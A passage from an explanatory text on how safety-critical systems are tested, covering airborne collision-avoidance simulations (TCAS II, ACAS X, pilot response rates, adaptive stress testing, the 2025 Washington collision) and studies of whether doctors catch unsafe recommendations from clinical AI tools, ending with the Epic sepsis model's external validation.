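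The result is optimal only for the penalties and probabilities that people put in. Holland and colleagues' first version reversed the direction of its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS did. In one simulated encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. They went through nine versions in fifteen months.

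### From radar recordings to a risk ratio

A test of either system starts with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used one that Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of US radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and contained 393,077 encounters. The model captures how features of an encounter depend on one another, for example how likely an aircraft is to be climbing at a given altitude. It can generate any number of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones.

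Espindle and colleagues generated 500,000 encounters. Most encounters are harmless, so they drew the dangerous ones more often than they occur and gave each of them less weight in the final count, a technique called importance sampling. They then simulated each encounter several times: with no collision-avoidance system, with TCAS on one aircraft, and with TCAS on both.

A run counts as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same moment. The main result is the risk ratio:

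risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) ÷ P(near collision without it)

A risk ratio of 100% means that the system makes no difference, and 0% means that it prevents every near collision. Without TCAS, about 0.31% of the simulated encounters ended in a near collision. With TCAS version 7.1 on both aircraft and both pilots responding, the risk ratio was 1.59%. In a million such encounters, that would reduce the number of near collisions from about 3,100 to 49. If the other aircraft had a transponder but no TCAS, the risk ratio was 12.29%.

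Some of the remaining near collisions would not have happened without TCAS. Espindle and colleagues split the 1.59% into 1.28% that TCAS failed to resolve and 0.31% that it induced, for example by sending an aircraft towards another one that then changed course. Regulators examine induced cases closely because a system that causes accidents is harder to defend than one that fails to prevent them.

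The ratio also depends on the airspace. An earlier analysis tested one of the two changes in version 7.1 with a European encounter model. The risk ratio was 2.0% when both pilots responded, close to the American result, but 20.2% when one pilot did not respond, about twice the American figure. In the European model, 35% to 55% of the aircraft were flying level, compared with 60% to 75% in the American one. TCAS predicts the altitude of a climbing or descending aircraft less accurately.

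### The simulated pilot

In the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard pilot model, the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds after the first advisory and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. If the advisory changes, the pilot responds after 2.5 seconds, and accelerates at 0.35 g if the new advisory reverses direction or instructs the pilot to climb or descend faster.

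Suppose an aircraft is flying level and receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before closest approach. After the 5-second delay, the standard pilot needs about 3 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. By closest approach the aircraft has gained about 460 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet, so a pilot who waited 15 seconds would gain only about 210 feet.

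To allow for pilots who ignore advisories, testers usually run the encounters twice, once with both pilots responding and once with one pilot never responding, and combine the results:

P(R) = R × P(100%) + (1 − R) × P(0%)

R is the probability that the second pilot responds. P(100%) is the near-collision probability when both pilots always respond, and P(0%) is the probability when one of them never does. Dividing everything by the near-collision probability without TCAS turns these into risk ratios. For version 7.1, Espindle and colleagues found 1.59% with both responding and 9.61% with one not responding. If the second pilot responds 62% of the time, a figure from US radar data, the risk ratio is

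0.62 × 1.59% + 0.38 × 9.61% = 4.6%

which is almost three times the figure for perfect pilots.

The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. In those encounters TCAS has no effect, so the risk ratio is 100%. If each pilot responds with probability R, independently of the other, the calculation becomes

R² × 1.59% + 2R(1 − R) × 9.61% + (1 − R)² × 100%

| Probability that a pilot responds | Usual formula | Both pilots may ignore the advisory |
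|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 62% | 4.6% | 19.6% |

If each pilot follows the advisory 62% of the time, independently of the other, both ignore it in about 14% of encounters, and those encounters account for most of the risk. The pilots' responses may not be independent, since both may decide to do nothing when they can see each other clearly, and both may obey in poor visibility.

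By the usual formula, upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 lowers the risk ratio from 4.74% to 4.64% when pilots respond 62% of the time. Raising the response rate by slightly more than one percentage point would have achieved the same reduction.

### What pilots do in the air

The 62% figure comes from Londner and Moss (2017), *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*. They analysed radar recordings of 80,955 encounters near large US airports between 2008 and 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. This criterion is lenient, because the advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute and the standard pilot would reach that rate from level flight in about 8 seconds.

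Even so, pilots responded in only 56% of the encounters. The rate rose to 62% after Londner and Moss excluded approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft land side by side and TCAS often gives needless alerts. Outside those approaches, pilots followed 69% of descend advisories and 58% of climb advisories. When an advisory would have reversed a climb or descent already under way, they followed it 47% of the time.

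European results depend heavily on how analysts define a response. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, summarises a study of 1,176 advisories. One scoring method requires the aircraft to have reached the advised vertical speed. The other also counts pilots as complying if they are still accelerating towards that speed as the standard model expects. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were complying in 38% of cases by the first method and 55% by the second. Under the second method, a further 31% of responses were weak, meaning in the right direction but too slow or too gentle.

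Stroeve reports that pilots ignored the advisory or moved the opposite way in only 10% of these cases, although the share was 27% for climb and descend advisories. In the pilot survey, the overall share of advisories not followed was similar, at about 11%. A tester could therefore use any value from 0.38 to 0.9 in the formula and cite European data for it. None of these values would describe a pilot who responds weakly, because the formula allows only a perfect response or none.

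A low response rate near a busy airport may partly reflect good judgement, because a pilot who correctly ignores a needless advisory is showing appropriate reliance. More than 80% of TCAS advisories in the US recordings occur during normal operations, according to Holland and colleagues. In 51% of cases, the aircraft were using a routine procedure that keeps them 500 feet apart vertically while the pilots watch each other. US rules allow pilots to disregard an advisory if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can keep safely clear of it. Of the reasons surveyed pilots gave for not following an advisory, 45% involved seeing or avoiding the other aircraft themselves.

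However, IATA and EUROCONTROL warn pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one that triggered the advisory. Ignoring an advisory also reduces the protection of people in the other aircraft. The European study found cases where aircraft passed with much less vertical separation because a pilot had not responded correctly, but too few to draw a statistical conclusion.

Testers need to know how often pilots respond in encounters that would otherwise end in a near collision, but such encounters are too rare to measure this rate. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters and compared two models of how pilots respond to climb and descend advisories. One used an average response rate of 66% in every encounter, and the other varied the rate with the encounter's geometry. The second model gave a higher risk because pilots were less likely to respond in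 the encounters where responding would have helped most. But Londner and Moss had estimated the rates from mostly safe encounters, so their result assumes that pilots in real danger respond as they would in a harmless encounter with the same geometry. Pilots might instead respond more reliably when the danger is obvious.

Some problems with how pilots and the software interacted appeared only in service. Version 7.0 used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Between 2001 and 2005, European monitoring found an unexpectedly high number of pilots doing the opposite, for example by climbing faster. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Simulations with the standard pilot model could not have revealed this fault because the model does not include misunderstood instructions.

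The evidence that TCAS II reduces collisions is encouraging but imprecise. IATA and EUROCONTROL put the reduction in mid-air collision risk at a factor of about five, a risk ratio of roughly 20%. That is far worse than the 1.59% from simulations with perfect pilots, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first concerns collisions and the second near collisions between two equipped aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the risk has fallen by 90% since airliners had to carry TCAS, citing a 2024 presentation by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). TCAS accounts for only part of that fall, and there was no comparison group of airliners flying without it.

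### Letting instruments and pilots vary

Conventional tests simplify instruments as well as pilots. Engineers simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then add a typical altimeter error to the simulated miss distance. Stroeve checked this shortcut by including the errors in the simulation. He created four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near collision without an advisory, and ran each encounter 20 times with different random errors, for a million runs per set for each system.

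The shortcut usually underestimated the risk. Its estimates were 5% to 8% too low for TCAS II and 9% to 39% too low for ACAS Xa, excluding encounters between aircraft on straight paths, where near collisions almost disappeared. The shortcut adds a small error at the end of a single run, so it cannot reproduce how a small altimeter error during an encounter can change which advisory the system issues and lead to a completely different outcome. In one encounter where the second pilot did not respond, two runs with slightly different sensor errors ended with vertical separations of 1,380 feet and 53 feet.

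Stroeve then varied how the pilots responded. The table gives the number of near collisions left per 10,000 encounters, with TCAS II first and ACAS Xa second. In the middle column, each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory but will probably follow a later one. In the last column, a pilot who ignores the first advisory also ignores all later ones. Reaction times and accelerations also vary in those two columns.

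| Paths of the aircraft | Both pilots follow the standard model | 10% ignore the first advisory but may reconsider | 10% ignore every advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | under 1 / 0 | 12 / 14 | 111 / 103 |
| With turns | 21 / under 1 | 39 / 31 | 134 / 119 |
| With changes in vertical speed | 18 / 16 | 47 / 43 | 163 / 154 |
| With both | 39 / 34 | 76 / 95 | 195 / 211 |

In each row, the change in pilot behaviour adds more than 100 near collisions, while the two systems never differ by more than about 20. All the numbers in the last column exceed 100 because, if each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory, both do so in 1% of encounters, and no software can help them. Giving pilots a second chance to comply removes more than half of the risk, so how they react to a repeated or strengthened advisory deserves more attention than testers have given it. European radar data suggest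 that pilots comply better with later advisories than with the first.

ACAS Xa had the lower risk with standard pilots, but it lost more of its advantage once instruments and reaction times varied. Stroeve suggests that its developers may have tuned it using estimates from the same altimeter shortcut, which made it especially good at the simplified test. TCAS II has cruder rules, which could not be fitted as closely to the test's assumptions. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Stroeve does not conclude that either system is better overall. He used a development version of ACAS Xa, set all the closest approaches at 12,000 feet and did not match the mix of encounters to any real airspace.

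If pilots are the largest source of risk, one option is to automate the response. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory while the pilot watches, ready to take over. This would reduce missed and late responses, but the system would then be acting instead of only advising, and testers would have to measure how well pilots supervise it.

### How much ACAS Xa improves on TCAS II

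In the 2013 simulations by Holland and colleagues, the risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a 59% reduction. ACAS X also issued at least 50% fewer advisories in total and 28% fewer disruptive advisories, which require a climb or descent. A 2022 European validation study, which Stroeve cites, found smaller safety gains of 16% to 24% when pilots follow the advisories and 47% when one of them does not. It also found about 60% fewer advisories. Both this study and an earlier validation found some situations in which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II.

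The ratios are useful for comparing two systems within one study, but ratios from different studies are hard to compare. Studies using Lincoln Laboratory's US encounter model found a risk ratio for TCAS of 1.59% in 2009, 3.60% in 2013 and 0.8% in 2015, presumably because the researchers set up the simulations differently. A regulator who took the pass mark from one study and the result from another could approve or reject the same system depending on which studies they chose.

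The drop in advisories may matter as much as the better logic, because pilots who receive fewer needless advisories might be more willing to follow the rest. Simulations cannot test this, because testers set the simulated pilots' response rates in advance.

### Searching for likely failures

As the 3/n rule implies, random simulation is a slow way to study rare failures. Most runs end safely, so engineers may have only a handful of failures from which to learn why a system fails. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) search directly for the most probable failures.

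Every step of the simulation involves chance, for instance in whether a pilot starts to turn or changes vertical speed. Normally a random number generator decides. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses the random seed, the number that determines what the generator produces. It tries many sequences of seeds and spends more time on the promising ones, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already been successful in programs for the board game Go. The search program doesn't need access to the internals of the collision-avoidance software, so it can test the actual code.

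The program scores each sequence on two things. For every step, it adds the logarithm of that step's probability:

log P(s₁ | s₀) + log P(s₂ | s₁) + … = log [P(s₁ | s₀) × P(s₂ | s₁) × …]

The most probable sequence of events therefore has the highest sum. If the run ends without a near collision, the program subtracts a large penalty that grows with the distance between the aircraft. The search therefore looks for near collisions, and favours the most likely among them. Without the probability term, the search might find only absurd cases, such as two pilots swerving violently towards each other.

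Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X. They found near collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters they searched and 25% of those with three aircraft. These percentages are not failure rates, because the program deliberately selected chance events that would lead to near collisions. It found far more near collisions than random simulation did in the same computing time.

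In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the pilot's 5-second delay, so the one told to climb was by then below the other. Fast turns left too little time to recover, and some pilots were already accelerating the wrong way when the advisory arrived. Failures usually involved two or three of these problems together. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three crews received an instruction to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft gained no separation. The developers already knew about that fault, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The search found it unprompted, which is reassuring, but finding an unknown fault would have been stronger evidence of the method's value.

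The simulated sensors in this study had no errors, and every pilot eventually obeyed every advisory, so the search could not find the kind of failure that mattered most in Stroeve's results. In principle, testers could let the program determine whether each pilot responds, with a probability taken from radar data.

### The Washington collision and the move to ACAS X

On 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The airliner's TCAS II gave its crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory.

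The system was working as designed. Wagner writes that TCAS II withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when climbing. The designers chose these limits to avoid nuisance alerts near airports. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts*. TCAS II would have passed a test against its specification, because the specification itself left this gap. Simulations built from ordinary encounter data can easily leave it out too. When Espindle and colleagues compared their encounter model with real advisories, the lowest altitude band began at 1,000 feet.

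Replacing TCAS II with the current version of ACAS Xa would not have solved this problem, because ACAS Xa has the same limits. In the NTSB's simulation of the accident, it gave a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II. When the investigators lowered the minimum altitude for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters that is still in development, reduced the risk in simulation by more than half, even with the airliner's TCAS II unchanged. A simulated system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast would have given the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

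How much of the 90% would be achieved in service depends on how pilots respond. Following an advisory to climb during a landing means reversing the descent and abandoning the approach close to the ground. Londner and Moss found that pilots followed fewer than half of the advisories that required such a reversal, even outside parallel approaches. More alerts near the runway could also lead to more needless go-arounds, and crews might learn to discount them. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* collected pilots' opinions on lower limits to support a team at RTCA, the body that writes US avionics standards. One of its scenarios used a limit of 500 feet, which would still have blocked new advisories during the last 200 feet of the airliner's descent in Washington. Such discussions can reveal objections that a simulation would miss, but they cannot measure how often crews would break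 off a landing.

The standards bodies finished the technical standards for ACAS Xa in September 2018, and the FAA has approved them. The system uses the same antennas and displays as TCAS II and works alongside it, so airlines could introduce it gradually. When the NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026, no US rule required the system, and the board recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory. The board also wants the altitude limits lowered if an evaluation supports it. It has criticised the ALERT Act, a bill proposed in response to the collision. The bill would require the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible but would not require it to adopt them.

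## An intensive-care adviser: can doctors catch unsafe recommendations?

The aviation simulations took the pilots' response rate as an input. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London (2025) used a simulation to measure doctors' response rate in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a mock hospital room with an AI adviser that sometimes recommended dangerous doses, and recorded which recommendations the doctors would have stopped.

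The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors support these patients' circulation with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. This makes an AI adviser attractive but also hard to test, because there is no known correct dose to compare its recommendations with.

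### Six patients and two dangerous recommendations

Each doctor saw six simulated patients. The patient was a mannequin next to a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor examined the patient, prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription and ask again for a senior opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers asked this separately because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

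The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI system. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with "unsafe" defined as an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to greatly increase the vasopressor dose in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would start with some trust in the tool.

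Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts recommendations that doctors didn't stop but asked for a senior opinion on. It compares this with the 29% for safe recommendations, which excludes such requests. Doctors wanted a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the figure including those requests must be between 36% and 65%.

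Counting a request for help as a catch is fairly reasonable, since a second doctor would often have noticed the problem. But doctors had already asked for help with 40% of patients before seeing any advice, so many of the requests had little to do with the AI. Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only where senior advice is available. On a night shift with one consultant at home, the lower figure may be closer to how often unsafe advice would be caught.

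In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted a dangerous recommendation that they had just decided to stop. That is too few to estimate a rate, and a real colleague might be more persuasive than an actor following a script.

The stop rate misses another effect. Doctors changed their prescription after 46% of the recommendations, and Festor and colleagues measured how far the advice had moved them:

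influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, the tool recommends 0.50 and the doctor settles on 0.18. The doctor moved 0.08 of the 0.40 gap between the plan and the recommendation, so the tool's influence is 0.2. Influence measured this way did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so a doctor could reject a dangerous dose and still move towards it. However, the doctors who moved furthest tended to ask for a second opinion.

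### Oversight as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. The d′ measure from the insulin example shows how well they tell bad doses from good ones. For the Imperial doctors it is

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5

With this many recommendations, the true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9. This whole range is well below the value of about 2.9 needed to meet the illustrative pass marks for the insulin tool. With a d′ of 1.5, doctors could stop 95% of unsafe recommendations only by also stopping more than half of the safe ones.

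Some of those 29% may not have been mistakes. Doctors in the study prescribed very different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice, so a recommendation that the researchers called safe could look wrong to a competent doctor with different habits. If so, d′ understates the doctors' skill.

The test also could not grade individual doctors. A doctor who caught both unsafe recommendations would have a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, describes a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors there were to catch. With this correction, a doctor with a perfect score at Imperial would get 83% (2.5/3) for unsafe recommendations and 10% (0.5/5) for safe ones. The resulting d′ of about 2.2 is still below the pass marks.

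In the simulation, one recommendation in three was unsafe. A hospital would surely withdraw a real tool that was wrong that often, so the table shows what would happen to 10,000 recommendations at lower error rates if doctors still stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Unsafe ones stopped | Unsafe ones missed | Safe ones stopped | Share of stopped recommendations that were unsafe |
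|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three (the simulation) | 2,767 | 567 | 1,933 | 59% |
| 10% | 830 | 170 | 2,610 | 24% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 2,871 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 2,897 | 0.3% |

At an error rate of 1%, doctors would stop almost 3,000 recommendations to catch 83 dangerous ones. They would also lose whatever benefit the tool offered in the other 2,871 cases. Doctors who found that nearly all their objections were needless would probably start objecting less often.

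They might even be right to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is

β = (share of safe recommendations ÷ share of unsafe ones) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed error)

A doctor should stop a recommendation when the impression it gives is at least β times as likely to come from an unsafe dose as from a safe one. The Imperial doctors behaved as if β were about 0.74. With two safe recommendations for every unsafe one, this threshold is best if missing an unsafe dose is 2.7 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If only 1% of recommendations were unsafe, missing an unsafe dose would have to be more than 130 times as bad for the same threshold to be best.

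If it were 20 times as bad, a doctor with the same d′ would do best to stop about 3.5% of safe recommendations and only 38% of unsafe ones. The catch rate would fall by more than half, even though the doctor would be just as skilled. A hospital that wants doctors to catch most errors from a fairly reliable tool therefore has to make the errors easier to recognise, because telling doctors to be more suspicious mainly leads to more needless stops.

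### What happens when errors become rare

People do seem to raise their threshold when what they are looking for is rare. The clearest evidence from real clinical work concerns finding cancers, not checking AI advice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the routine work of a hospital's screening service. Because they spread the cases over nine months, the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case.

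In routine work the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The laboratory differed in other ways too, but the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers there, which would probably make them less careful and more likely to miss cancers.

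Volunteers in laboratory searches also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Asking more people may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgments reduced most kinds of error. It did not reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained a target, because in one of the experiments most individuals were already missing it. This is a reason for caution about the 92% figure, which assumes that a second doctor would catch what the first one let through.

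Testers could not safely plant rare errors in a tool's advice on vasopressor doses during ordinary work, because real patients need the treatment immediately. Evans and colleagues could use a similar method safely in mammography because radiologists read the mammograms hours or days after the scan, and the researchers could block the report on an invented patient.

Simulating a realistic error rate would be safe but very slow. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe, doctors would have to treat 7,600 simulated patients to see 76 unsafe recommendations. Each patient took about five and a half minutes at Imperial, so this would take nearly 700 hours of doctors' time. The high error rate was a sensible compromise for a first study, but it means that 83% is probably closer to a best case than to a forecast.

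### Did the explanations help?

Many developers add explanations to a tool's output, hoping users will notice bad reasoning. The test of this transparency is whether users stop more unsafe recommendations, or fewer safe ones, when they can see the explanations.

The Imperial screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives;
- how it expected the dose to change the patient's risk of dying in the short term;
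- the five patient measurements that had influenced it most;
- the three past cases in its training data that had influenced it most.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, but produced usable data for only 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The doctors fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, and almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

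Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to explanations between safe and unsafe recommendations. The usual summary, that explanations drew no more attention when doctors needed them most, is therefore a little too strong. A bigger problem is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, so even a doctor who studied them closely would have found no sign of the error there. The researchers kept the explanations the same to limit the number of conditions. They suggest a fuller experiment with six conditions, combining safe and unsafe advice with good, poor and absent explanations.

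The doctors found the explanations useful, rating them 3.2 out of 4 on average. But their ratings of the four types of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at each type, so a satisfaction survey would have been a poor substitute for observing their behaviour.

A randomised experiment comes closer to the right test. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI help. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

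Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those without help, by 12.2 percentage points, and more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis, by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's errors. Their figures for the cases that GPT-4 got wrong support this only in part:

| What the radiologists saw | Share who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
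|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| List of five (first diagnosis wrong) | 63% to 80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. The list seems to have made radiologists much worse at catching errors, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. Radiologists were no better at catching errors with the step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often, in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after an analysis adjusted for this, but it disappeared in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, so these comparisons are fragile.

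The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful. A developer who chose between them by asking users could easily have picked the list.

### Why doctors catch some errors and follow others

Other experiments found doctors far less able to resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

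The error rate was almost the same as at Imperial, so a high error rate does not by itself make people vigilant. The kind of error probably matters more. The Imperial researchers chose doses far outside normal practice, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the stop rate. A wrong rating of an ambiguous mammogram is much easier to believe. The Imperial doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with.

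The briefing also warned the doctors that the tool had done well on stored data from several sources but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively, on new patients. A hospital that had just bought an approved product would tell its staff something more reassuring. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who had not. Both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, so the warning's effect on vigilance may be modest.

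More training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT advice available to some of them. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than colleagues who had access to error-free advice.

The Imperial doctors were also under no time pressure, unlike most doctors in a real intensive-care unit. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested its effect with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and, two weeks later, with a real AI model that was highly accurate on only about half the images. They did half of each round against the clock. In about 7% of all the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer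 after seeing wrong advice. (An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test.)

Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and moved the experts' estimates closer to the AI's figure in general. A test that recorded only whether doctors accepted or stopped a dose would miss these effects, even though the size of a dosing error can determine whether the patient is harmed.

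In all these studies, a doctor could in principle have recognised a wrong answer from the case in front of them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied errors that become visible only over many patients. The researchers invented a disease and a drug and showed 105 physicians a series of 60 patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

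The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Their own decisions helped create the impression that the drug worked better for the first group. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, a typical physician would have seen about 19 of those 30 recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others.

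In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest. Recovery rates were the same in both groups, so the earlier explanation cannot account for the difference in ratings. The physicians seem to have given more weight to the label than to the outcomes.

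The Imperial doctors could check each dose against years of experience, while the physicians in this study knew only what they learned about the disease from the AI and the outcomes. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been reasonable in that position. The physicians also had limited evidence, since a typical one in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Even a perfect statistical analysis of so few patients could not have ruled out a difference of 28 percentage points between the groups' recovery rates.

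A simulation with planted extreme doses therefore does little to show whether a hospital would notice a tool that is slightly wrong for a whole class of patients. No single doctor is well placed to notice that, but pooling the records of 20 physicians like these would cut the margin of error to about 6 points. The better test is therefore whether anyone at the hospital is combining the records and comparing the outcomes.

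## Hospital sepsis alerts: when accuracy falls at a new site

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers used thousands of patient records to check the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn staff of sepsis, the condition in the Imperial simulation. The model's developer, Epic Systems, had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. On Michigan's patients the AUC was 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

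The model runs inside Epic's electronic health record, the software in which staff order tests and look up results. Several times an hour, it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher risk of developing sepsis. The original version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as a laboratory result or a medication, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports.

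Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two Houston emergency departments where a pop-up interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. Staff saw no alert for a patient whose chart they didn't open, even though overlooked patients most need one.

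### The Michigan validation and Epic's reply

The Michigan team examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (about 7%). At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

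The AUC measures how well the scores rank patients with sepsis above those without it, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Hospital Pharmacy Europe incorrectly reported it as the share of cases found.

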